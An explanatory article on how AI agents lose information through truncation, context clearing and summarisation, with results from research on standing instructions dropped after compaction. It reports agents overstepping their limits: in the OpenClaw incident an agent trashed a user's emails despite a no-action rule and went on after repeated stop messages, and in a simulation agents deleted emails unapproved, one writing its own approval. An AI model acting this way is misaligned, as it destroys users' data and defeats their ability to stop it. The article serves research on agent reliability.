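# Memory loss, context truncation and partial observation in multi-agent AI systems

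## How do AI agents store information, and where do they lose it?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or writing to another agent. The model retains nothing about the task between calls, so the text it receives in each call must include everything it needs to take into account. This text is called the context, and ordinary software called the harness assembles it for each call. Engineers measure the context's length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every model has a maximum length, called the context window.

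Long tasks outgrow the context window, so the harness has to shorten the history, drop parts of it or move them elsewhere. When several agents share a task, each has its own context with its own gaps. An agent may therefore act without a fact that was in its context an hour earlier, or that another agent on the team still has. This matters for safety because other agents rely on the agent's work, and people judge its conduct, assuming it had the facts.

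### One turn of the agent loop

OpenAI publishes the source code of its coding agent Codex, so the agent's loop is easy to inspect. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the harness puts before the user's first message: general instructions for the model, definitions of the tools it may request, a description of file permissions and network access, any instructions from the user's configuration files, and the current directory.

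*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a short session in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a file called main.py. On the first call, the model returns a request to print the file, and the harness runs the command and appends the file's contents to the history. On the second call, the model receives that history, locates the fault on line 42 and returns a request to edit it. On the third, it returns a request to run the tests. The long test output pushes the history over Codex's length threshold, so Codex shortens it before the fourth call. The shortened history has limited room for the user's original request, the diagnosis and the test failures. If the failures are dropped, the model lacks the information about what still needs fixing, and if the diagnosis is dropped, the agent may lose track of the repair it had already chosen.

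The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool request. Bolin calls everything from the user's message to that point one turn, and a single turn can hold hundreds of tool calls. The history normally only grows until the harness first shortens it, and each prompt begins with an unchanged copy of the previous one. Codex works this way for speed, since the provider can reuse earlier computation. Anyone who has a late prompt from this phase can also cut it back to see what the model had at an earlier call. This no longer works once the harness has rewritten the history.

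Models reason less well as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, so harnesses usually shorten the context before it reaches the window's hard limit.

Agents often keep the full transcript on disk, but writing a fresh summary of it for every call would be expensive and slow. Tirmazi and colleagues consider a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history. At the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, deriving a 100,000-token summary from that history costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes, and the agent would have to repeat this for each query. Deployed agents therefore carry the summary forward and build the next one on top of it. So when an agent loses information, the text usually still exists somewhere but no longer reaches the model.

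### What the harness removes

Length limits can remove text before the model has seen it. According to Anthropic's *Common workflows*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, includes the contents of a file the user mentions only if they fit a limit, 25,000 tokens by default, and leaves out text files larger than 256KB. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that saves any tool result longer than 8,000 characters to a scratch file and gives the model a 500-character preview with the file's location. OpenDev can also shorten smaller results, for example by replacing the output of a file read with a one-line note that the read took place and a count of lines and characters. Cutting a text at a length limit without summarising it is called truncation, and it means the model receives only part of what the tool produced.

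Other results reach the model and disappear later. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context editing* describes a setting that, by default, starts to clear the oldest tool results once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces each of the others with a placeholder. The model's own tool calls stay visible unless the developer chooses otherwise, so a later prompt shows that the agent ran a particular search but not what it found. The rationale is that the model has already processed the old results, which is reasonable if it wrote down what mattered at the time. OpenDev replaces old results with short pointers to saved copies when the context is 80 per cent full. At 85 per cent, it overwrites old results with a bare marker and saves no copy.

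Compaction goes further and replaces older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that can produce the summary at the developer's request or at a token threshold, and can keep the most recent turns word for word. A variant that runs in the developer's own software replaces the entire history. In Anthropic's illustration, close to 100,000 tokens become two or three thousand. By default, this variant prompts the model to record the user's request and constraints, the work done so far, technical findings and failed approaches, next steps, and any promises made to the user. Anthropic lists tasks that need precise recall of early details among the less suitable uses. OpenAI's service instead returns an encrypted item that the next model call can use but a person who opens the saved history cannot read. OpenAI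 describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable."

Tirmazi and colleagues sort these methods into selection, which keeps some of the original items and drops the rest, and generation, which writes a new text. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line, rely on generated summaries. Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent, can also thin out tool results, and Claude Code tries such steps, which need less computation, before it summarises. Selection leaves gaps, but the remaining text is exactly what someone wrote or a tool returned. A summary can omit the same material without showing where, and it may also contain slight errors.

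### Memory outside the context

The message history is the simplest memory an agent has. Designers add other stores to keep information beyond the context window or after a session ends.

MemGPT, a well-known early design from 2023, borrowed from operating systems, which move data between a computer's fast working memory and its disk. It treated the context as the working memory and kept two slower tiers behind it: a searchable database of all past messages, and an archive for documents and long-term knowledge (Du, 2026, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*). The model moved text between the tiers by calling functions. Many researchers in those years called such systems "LLM memory", but *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes them as early agent memory and sorts the field by what a memory is for. Factual memory records what the agent has learned about its users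 and environment, experiential memory holds lessons from earlier tasks, and working memory manages information within the current task.

A folder of notes can serve any of these purposes. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences carry over. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a general version for developers, in which the model requests operations on a directory of files and the developer's application performs them. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might be reset at any moment. These notes survive compaction because they are stored outside the history, but they can still be truncated. When the model views a file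 of more than 16,000 characters, it should expect a shortened text and must request the rest by line number.

Larger stores need a search step. Many hold each record as a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another, and return the nearest matches to a query. Others are databases that can answer exact questions, such as which calls to a given service failed in the past week. Hu and colleagues describe any such memory using three operations. Formation turns new material, such as a tool result, into candidate records. Evolution adds the candidates to the store and may merge duplicates, settle conflicts and discard records that seem of little use. Retrieval selects what goes into the context for the next action. A fact can be lost at any of these points if the agent never records it, a later clean-up deletes it or merges it into a more general record, or the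 search misses it.

A search can easily miss the record an agent needs. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a search for text that resembles the question may well return something else. At worst, the agent has no sign that the record exists and so never looks for it, which Du calls "memory blindness". The failure produces a somewhat worse answer but no error message.

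Before OpenDev summarises a conversation, it saves the full conversation to a file and puts the file's location in the summary. Bui claims this makes compaction effectively non-lossy. The file does preserve everything, but the model regains a detail only when the agent opens the file, and something in the context has to prompt it to do so. If a summary leaves out a warning, it may well also leave out any hint that there was one.

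In teams of agents, information can also be lost between one agent and another. An orchestrator agent delegates part of its work to a subagent, which runs in a separate context. In OpenDev, the subagent starts without the orchestrator's history, may read thousands of lines of code, and returns a summary. OpenDev separates the contexts so that the subagent's search doesn't fill the orchestrator's context, but this leaves each agent without most of what the other has seen. OpenDev also doesn't save the subagent's messages to the session record.

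Memory that outlasts one context can be private to an agent or shared by a team. Du finds that current frameworks either let every agent see all of the memory or give each agent its own store and no access to the others. Shared memory lets an agent look up more, but a record affects an agent's next action only after it is retrieved into that agent's context.

### Absent text and unused text

Truncation, clearing, compaction, failed retrieval and separate contexts all leave the model without some piece of text, but a model can also fail to act on text that is in its context. Bui describes a coding agent instructed to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first few turns, but stops some 20 tool calls later, after file contents and command output have accumulated. The instruction is still at the top of the context, and Bui attributes the failure to the model's attention shifting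 towards recent messages. Du describes a related effect called attentional dilution, in which the model uses any one piece of text less reliably as the context gets longer, and uses material in the middle least reliably.

Losing text from the context and failing to use text that is still there look alike from outside, since in both cases the agent breaks a rule it once followed, but they need different repairs. Missing text has to be restored from a store, if a copy survives. For text that is present but poorly used, OpenDev repeats the relevant instruction in a short message just before the next model call. A copy of the exact context shows whether the text was there, but not whether it influenced what the model did. Compaction shortens the context, which may help the model use what remains, but it loses whatever the summary left out.

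### Partial observation

Even an agent that lost nothing would see only part of its world. Suppose the world is in state s. Agent i does not receive s itself. It receives an observation oᵢ that depends on s:

oᵢ = Oᵢ(s)

The function Oᵢ represents everything between the world and the agent, including the agent's tools, its permissions and the length limits of its harness. Observation is partial when different states can produce the same oᵢ, so the agent cannot tell from oᵢ which state it is in. For example, if a harness delivers only the first lines of a test report, the model can receive the same text whether every test passed or one failed near the end.

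Hu and colleagues use a fuller version, oᵢ = Oᵢ(s, hᵢ, Q), where Q is the task and hᵢ is the part of the interaction history that agent i can see. Clearing and compaction make an agent forget by shrinking hᵢ, so its observation can become poorer even when the state s has not changed. Two agents on one team will usually have different histories, and so different observations of the same state.

Du connects this to the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in decision theory. In this model, the agent never sees the state directly, so it acts on a belief state, an internal summary of its history. Ideally the summary is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps everything in the history that would help the agent choose its next action. Classical methods update the belief state by the rules of probability. Agents that run on language models use written summaries, notes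 and search indexes instead. These are less rigorous, and nothing guarantees that the information they lose is irrelevant.

### Five things that can come apart

The question of what an agent knew tends to combine several separate questions. Suppose a subagent runs a program's tests. Two fail, another deletes records from a live database, and the harness delivers only the first 40 lines of output.

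| | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The actual events and their effects on the world | Two tests fail and a third deletes records |
| What the tool produced | The full result, before any cut | 2,000 lines that name both failures and do not mention the deletion |
| What reached the model | The text in the context for one particular call | 40 lines, all of them reporting passes |
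| What the log kept | The record that someone can consult afterwards | All 2,000 lines, or just the 40, depending on the harness |
| What other agents believe | What their own contexts lead them to treat as true | The orchestrator has received the message "tests pass" and prepares a release |

"Believe" is shorthand here and implies nothing about an inner life. A description of what reached the model also needs to include the time, because the 40 lines may be in the context for one call and gone by the next.

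The log can contain more or less than the model received. With context editing, Anthropic's service removes results from the prompt on its own side, but the developer's application keeps the unmodified history, so a log of that history includes results the model no longer received. The service's reply states how many results it cleared and how many tokens they held, so someone who has kept the replies can allow for the difference. OpenDev's session record, by contrast, omits text that the model running a subagent had in its context.

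## How much of an agent's history can a summary preserve?

A harness has to compact an agent's history before anyone knows which details the agent will need later. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) presents a case in which this is bound to cause errors. A tool reports coin tosses, the harness repeatedly compacts the history to a fixed length, and at some point the agent has to state the result of one particular toss.

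Suppose the tool has reported 1,000 coin tosses. If the harness knew in advance that the agent would need toss 412, it could keep one bit. Without that knowledge, it has to keep 1,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of tosses but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible summaries shorter than 1,000 bits, so with shorter summaries at least two sequences must share one. When the agent needs a toss where those two sequences differ, the model receives the same text in both cases and cannot reliably be right in both.

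According to *KVMem* (2026), a paper on running agents with very long histories on a consumer graphics card, any two histories that differ only in a detail the summary omits look the same to the model once only the summary remains. A better model could not tell them apart either, because the text it receives no longer contains the difference.

### Compaction as a one-way message

Tirmazi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They describe compaction as a game with two functions, a condenser and an interpreter. The condenser turns the history X into a message of at most B bits. A question q then arrives, and the interpreter has to answer it using only the message. When a model writes the summary, the condenser is the call that writes it and the interpreter is the later call that reads it.

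Computer scientists have long studied the same arrangement under the name of one-way communication. One party, by convention Alice, holds X, and another, Bob, holds q. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing q, and Bob has to answer without asking her for more. The one-way communication complexity of the problem, R(ε), is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's expected error at or below ε. Write B\*(ε) for the shortest summary that achieves the same error in the compaction game. The theorem is:

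B\*(ε) = R(ε)

The proof is short because a condenser and an interpreter are the same pair of functions as a procedure for Alice and Bob. If Alice runs the condenser and Bob runs the interpreter, the message is as long as the summary, and the answer is the same for every history and question. Conversely, Alice's part of any procedure can serve as the condenser and Bob's as the interpreter. The two minimum lengths are therefore equal. If the procedures involve random choices, the match holds for each outcome of those choices and so for the average. The theorem covers both the worst case over all histories and questions and the average over a known distribution of them.

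It allows decades of results about Alice and Bob to be applied to agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent scans a code repository and records the N external packages it uses. After compaction, a user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the repository uses any of them. The list could name any package, so the summary must contain enough information to determine whether the agent recorded any given package, which amounts to storing the whole set. If each package name takes m bits, and possible packages far outnumber recorded ones, the summary needs on the order of N × m bits, about as many as the original list.

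A lower bound like this one applies to every summariser, however capable, because it is derived by counting bits. Upper bounds are weaker guarantees, since they show that a short enough message exists but a language model may be unable to write or read it. The theorem also does not cover a questioner who reads the summary and then asks about its gaps. It covers only a single compaction, which is the most favourable case for the agent because the next one starts from what the first kept.

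Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, propose a general estimate of how much larger a summary must be when the question isn't known in advance. Their estimate is the question's entropy, roughly the number of bits needed to specify the question. This is much too low for the coin tosses. Specifying one toss out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but not knowing which toss will matter increases the required summary from one bit to 1,000.

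### Selecting passages or writing new text

Tirmazi and colleagues treat selection, which keeps only original items, as a special case of generation, which writes a new message, because the new message can list the selected items. Generation therefore never needs more space than selection in principle, and they prove that it sometimes needs less.

A summary that only selects items from the history can need more space than a newly written one. If there are n possible items, where n is a power of two, naming one takes log₂ n bits. The history contains some of these items, and the agent must later state exactly which. A newly written message can use one bit per possible item to record whether it occurred, which takes n bits. A selector can keep only items that occurred. Each of the 2ⁿ possible histories must leave a different set of items, or the agent will confuse two of them. There are only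 2ⁿ possible sets, so some history must leave the full set of n items. Only the history that contains all n items can do so, and keeping them takes n log₂ n bits. With 1,024 possible items, the written message takes 1,024 bits and selection takes up to 10,240.

This is an argument for codes more than for prose. The row of digits works because its reader knows which digit stands for which item, and nobody would expect an agent to write its summary that way unless asked. Tirmazi and colleagues asked for such a summary in a test on a deployed service.

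### A list of 15,000 web addresses

The test uses set membership, the question of whether a given item was on a list. If a few errors are tolerable, a Bloom filter can store enough information to check this in very little space. The filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. To record an item, a program calculates several positions from it and sets the bits there to one. To check an item, the program calculates its positions the same way. If any of those bits is still zero, the item was never recorded. If all are one, it probably was, but the filter sometimes accepts a new item because other items have set the same bits.

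A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/ε) bits per item for a false-positive rate of ε. Any method that avoids false negatives needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per item to guarantee that rate for arbitrary sets. At a rate of 1 per cent, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.64, so the filter needs about 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. A filter for 15,000 items needs about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

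Even this would not be enough for the agent with the package list. If a user supplies 300 flawed packages, the agent has to answer 300 membership questions at once, and with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95 per cent.

Tirmazi and colleagues gave 15,000 web addresses, about 910 kilobytes of text, to Anthropic's compaction endpoint with Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model that the service would discard the original messages, that it would be asked only whether particular addresses were on the list, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 of these questions, each in a separate request that contained only the compacted context. Half were about addresses on the list and half about other addresses from the same public dataset. They ran the test three times with different samples.

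After compaction, the model's error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 per cent. Always answering "no" would have given an error rate of 50 per cent. In a control run that kept the full list in the context, the error rate was 2 per cent, so the model could handle the questions and compaction caused the failure.

Each summary came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong only about a third of the time. The summaries fell short partly because of their length, which was about a tenth of the 18-kilobyte filter's size even though the prompt set no limit. They also described the list only in general terms, such as fake PayPal pages, files from botnets and sites about Montreal hockey, with instructions to judge each address by resemblance. These descriptions fit the dataset reasonably well but can't separate the addresses on the list from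 similar ones that were left off.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested one service, one model and one kind of question, and they don't generalise to other services or later versions. The comparison also puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because it had to write its summary as text, while an ordinary program builds a Bloom filter. They suggest giving agents a tool that maintains such a structure outside the context.

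### Summaries of summaries

Colaco and Lahjouji ran a small experiment to test how well a model remembers facts when each summary builds on the previous one. The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (tiny by current standards), read a long document in parts and had to remember twelve facts spread through it. When each summary overwrote the last, the model recalled between 33 and 56 per cent of the facts, and it recalled the fewest after the most compactions. When the original parts stayed in a searchable archive, it recalled about 95 per cent regardless of the number of compactions.

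Those facts were all stated in the document, but an agent often has to work something out from observations that mean little one at a time. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tests this with 56 small interactive worlds that have hidden rules. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps but doesn't explain the rules. Two of the lamps indicate the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the player has made one further move in between. The attempt ends after three moves without a correct completion.

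Liu calls one attempt a life and scores it from 0 to 5 by how far the player gets. Each life starts from a different position, so memorised moves are useless and only the rules carry over. Each world has a designer's note that states its rules in at most 300 characters. The model Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of lives without the note and 95.8 per cent with it, so 300 characters are enough to state the rules in a form an agent can use.

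Six conditions vary what passes from one life to the next. The last four conditions each have eight lives in a row, and Liu compares the average scores of lives five to eight.

| Condition | What the player has from earlier lives | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | Nothing, but receives the designer's note | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The previous note and the life just played |
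| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The previous note, the life just played and the records of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Everything, since one agent plays all eight lives in one conversation | No note |

All six models did worse in Relay than in Memory. The share of learning lost is (M − R) / (M − S), where S, R and M are the average scores in Solo, Relay and Memory. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.96 in Solo, 3.77 in Relay and 4.41 in Memory, so it lost 26 per cent. The loss ranged from 19 per cent for gpt-6-astra, the strongest model, to 48 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna. For four of the models, the eighth player in the chain did about as well as a single agent with full memory did in its fourth life. For the other two, the eighth player did about as well as the single agent did in its third life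 or earlier.

Relay differs from Memory in three ways, because the agent changes, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer works from an earlier note. The two remaining conditions separate these. With C for Compaction relay and F for Record relay:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

Liu ran all four sequences for three models, each on the ten worlds where it had lost most. For gpt-6.1-sol, changing the agent had no measurable effect. A new agent with the full records (F) scored 4.29, and the agent that had played the earlier lives (M) scored 4.24. Compressing the records once (C) lowered the score by 0.82 points to 3.47. Compressing them repeatedly (R) lowered it by another 1.82 to 1.65, which was 70 per cent of the loss. For gpt-6-astra, repeated compression accounted for 82 per cent. Letting the agent writing the note read the full record recovered these shares of the loss,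 even with the note kept at 300 characters. For the weaker gpt-5.6-terra, this recovered only 40 per cent.

Choosing the worlds with the largest measured loss probably exaggerates the effect, because worlds where a chain did badly by chance were more likely to be chosen. But the effect also appears across all 56 worlds, where the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or about 60 per cent. On the 29 worlds where Liu tried the full record with gpt-6-astra, the record recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 points lost.

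The loss may have occurred because the chains of notes preserved conclusions well but were poor at reaching new ones. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it almost nine times in ten. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only about one time in seven. For example, a lamp that blinks in one life may only become meaningful when compared with events in two others. If the writer leaves it out because it doesn't look important yet, the next player can't make that comparison. In worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve within two lives, it lost almost nothing.

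Better instructions did little to fix this. Liu asked writers to revise the inherited note, to mark what they had verified, or to keep a ledger of confirmed, rejected and open ideas, but none of these recovered as much as access to the record did. More space helped. With 1,500 characters, gpt-6.1-sol's ordinary relay result rose from 1.65 to 3.83, apparently because longer notes could include raw observations as well as conclusions. Increasing the limit to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

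Liu therefore recommends writing every summary from the raw record, which is kept outside the working context and so takes up storage rather than context. The summarizer must then reread that record each time. In these worlds the record is short, since it covers eight lives of at most 60 moves each. For a long coding session, the expense that Tirmazi and colleagues calculated may be acceptable at each compaction, though not at every call. But a history longer than the context window would not fit into one call, so the summarizer would have to search it or read it in parts, and could still miss the connection between two distant observations.

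### An agent unaware of its own loss

Asking a model directly for a fact can reveal that its summary left the fact out. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce 2,000 facts about drugs from 111,000 characters to 3,000, then asked it for individual facts. It answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60 per cent, and invented nothing. Zahn and Chana are proposing a rival memory system. The 40 per cent is also hard to take as a rate for the whole set, since 800 facts in 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four characters each. The lack of invented answers is still encouraging. The summaries of the web addresses also included a note that they could not store the list.

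During a task, though, there may be nobody to ask about the lost information, and the harness may not indicate that anything was removed. *COCOABENCH* (2026), a benchmark of 153 tasks that combine search, coding and reading images, describes an agent that had to extract and compare the main trial results for GLP-1 drugs, which are used for diabetes and weight loss, from 47 research papers. The agent retrieved several papers and extracted their data. As the history outgrew the context window, the harness dropped these early findings without telling the model.

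The agent repeatedly noted that earlier results were "missing", but it had no indication that it had already found them, so it fetched the same data again and restarted parts of the task. The new results also took up space, and the cycle continued until the run stopped at turn 71 with an incomplete answer.

From the agent's perspective, fetching the missing data was sensible. A short note in the context listing which papers it had processed and where the results were might well have stopped the cycle, provided the harness had saved those results somewhere. The benchmark's team presents this run as an example of one type of failure. A single run can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an agent can notice that information is missing and still misjudge why.

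### From designed tasks to ordinary work

The coin tosses and the web addresses are hard to summarise by design, because every item is equally likely to matter and none can be worked out from the rest. A software project has far more structure. Much of its history is repetition or dead ends, a good summariser can guess what the next steps will require, and the answer to a later question is often still in the code. The bounds still hold, but they limit the agent only when it needs more than the summary kept.

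Liu's worlds are also artificial. They are small and use invented words, and Liu kept only those that the checking model could rarely solve without the rules. Liu claims that the parts of the loss can be measured separately and that repeated compression was the largest part for the strongest models, although for gpt-5.6-terra a single compression caused about as much loss. Liu doesn't claim that losses of the same size occur in software engineering or other real work.

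On more realistic tasks, frequent compaction often does little visible harm. Belcak and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points on six benchmarks of long tasks. Their harness put the original task back into every new context, and most of the benchmarks let the agent inspect files or query its surroundings again. They accept that compaction loses information, and propose that the harness store every message where the agent can look it up. With such a record, the agent in the coin example could find any toss if it knew to look for it.

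An agent's benchmark score can stay level even when its summaries lose a good deal of information, because the agent recovers much of it by rereading its own work. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, give this as the reason summarization seems to do so little harm on these tests. They note that the agent can't recover rules stated only in the conversation, because they aren't in any file.

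## Why do standing instructions disappear when history is summarised?

A standing instruction is a rule, usually a sentence or two long, that is meant to hold for the rest of a task, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". Models that write summaries often leave such rules out, even when they describe the task well, and the agent then continues the task without the rule. The limits in the previous section don't explain this omission, because they apply to histories with more detail than a summary can hold, and a summary of several hundred words has room for a ten-word rule.

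### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked the agent to look at one more inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and during the compaction, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction". The agent began to clear the inbox with terminal commands. According to a comment in one of them, it would trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a keep list.

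Yue's explanation is plausible, but it is an inference. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch said it could not independently verify what happened and suggested that the agent may have fallen back on its instructions from the test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. A missed instruction would matter because Yue had asked only for suggestions, and losing a ban on acting doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to act.

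The agent's later claim to remember the rule is not evidence that the rule was in its context while it was deleting emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question restated the rule, which put it back into the context.

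The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes. The compaction she blamed can't have removed these messages, because she sent them after it happened. The screenshot doesn't show whether the harness failed to pass them to the model while it was busy, or the model received them and continued.

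Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The release notes for a version dated 24 February, the day after Yue's post, list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that trigger a stop (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that the software had treated at least two of her messages as ordinary chat. The new version still matches only complete phrases, so "Stop don't do anything" might well not have worked there either.

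Reports differ on the damage. *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) puts the number at more than 200, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The agent wrote in its apology that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archived emails still exist, and trashed emails usually remain for a while, so some of these accounts may describe the same outcome.

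### Repeating the inbox task

A single incident with an unverified cause can't show that compaction was responsible, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and had an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens). A scripted user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent had a tool for deleting emails, and the software didn't restrict its use. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. The user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

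The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction, then continued each one from its summary five times, using a different phrase such as "Continue." each time. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one in 30 of the 100 resulting sessions. The number of sessions with deletions fell to 13 when the user's first message after compaction restated the rule.

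The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left it out. In one session, the summary dropped the rule and also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. The agent then deleted ten emails. If something similar happened to Yue, it would explain why her agent acted at all.

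The result of zero in 100 before compaction needs some caution because five sessions share each summary, which leaves only 20 separate runs. The experiment also compares an early stage of the work with a later one, since no session continues past 100,000 tokens without compaction. The sessions with the restated rule are better evidence because they started from the same summaries and mailboxes as the others and differed only in the reminder.

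Still, 13 is high for a rule the user has just repeated. In one of these sessions, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues also built a wider test called CONPACT. It uses 15 standing instructions of five kinds, which govern what the agent may do, what information it may pass on, how it works, which of several equivalent answers it prefers, and what form its output takes. In the main test, the researchers put each instruction into the first user message of 150 long histories, 50 each of chats, tool use and web research. After compaction, another model judged whether the summary still contained the instruction. A human annotator who checked 50 of these judgments agreed with all of them.

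On average, the compacted histories retained 17 per cent of the instructions. This average combines eight compaction methods and three types of history, and the individual results range from 0 to 98 per cent. Five of the methods give a sense of the spread:

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the five most recent turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
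| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The six results for GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, average 50 per cent, while the other 18 average 6 per cent. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5.4-mini worked on histories of 220,000 tokens and the other models on histories of 100,000. But the overall average of 17 per cent clearly depends on which methods are included, and none of them used a leading model of 2026, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for agents in general.

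The summarisation prompts are part of the explanation. The Anthropic prompt in this test specifies a summary that lets the agent continue the task, including its state, next steps and lessons learned, but doesn't mention constraints. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for them, and both models in the table did much better with it on tool use and research, but worse on chats. The researchers made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first one may have looked like part of something long finished.

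The length of the history also matters. The summaries of 100,000-token histories were hardly longer than those of 10,000-token histories, so they had to cover ten times as much material in about the same space. On tool-use histories, retention reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens and fell as histories got longer. An instruction's position also had a large effect. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 per cent of instructions from the first user message, 57 per cent from the middle of the history and 80 per cent from the last user message. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. People tend to set ground rules at the start, where retention was lowest.

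Repeating a rule made it more likely to survive summarisation, and most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions. Calling it an important constraint also helped, but even then gpt-oss-120b kept fewer than 40 per cent of the instructions when summarising tool-use histories.

The researchers then tested whether the model would follow six of the instructions when it could respond freely or call tools. It complied in 28 per cent of cases when it had never received the rule and 32 per cent after compaction, so compaction had removed nearly all of the rule's effect. With the full history, which still contained the rule 100,000 tokens back, compliance was only 73 per cent. Compliance was almost 100 per cent when the researchers put the rule after the summary, immediately before the request, so the model was able to follow these rules.

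### Local rules and general safety norms

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests what happens when a situation calls for the lost rule. In each scenario of its benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent first receives a rule, for example that it must not email anyone outside the company. It then works through unrelated turns before being asked to do something the rule forbids, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

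Chen ran nine such tasks three times each, on seven models and under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in all. The main comparison uses two of the conditions, with 189 episodes each. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the violation rate was 30 per cent. It was highest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, at 59 per cent each, and zero for GLM-5.1.

In another condition, the agent never received the rule and carried out the forbidden request 47 per cent of the time. These requests are ordinary, so an agent without the rule often has no reason to refuse. "Violation" here describes the action and does not imply defiance.

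The loss affected two kinds of rule very differently. In the five tasks with rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, a required server region or a ban on emails in languages other than English, violations rose from 0 to 50 per cent. In the other four, which use general safety norms such as not deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 percentage points. Models learn in training to refuse many requests that break general norms, so they can do without the written rule, but general training cannot teach them a particular company's spending limit. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of this problem.

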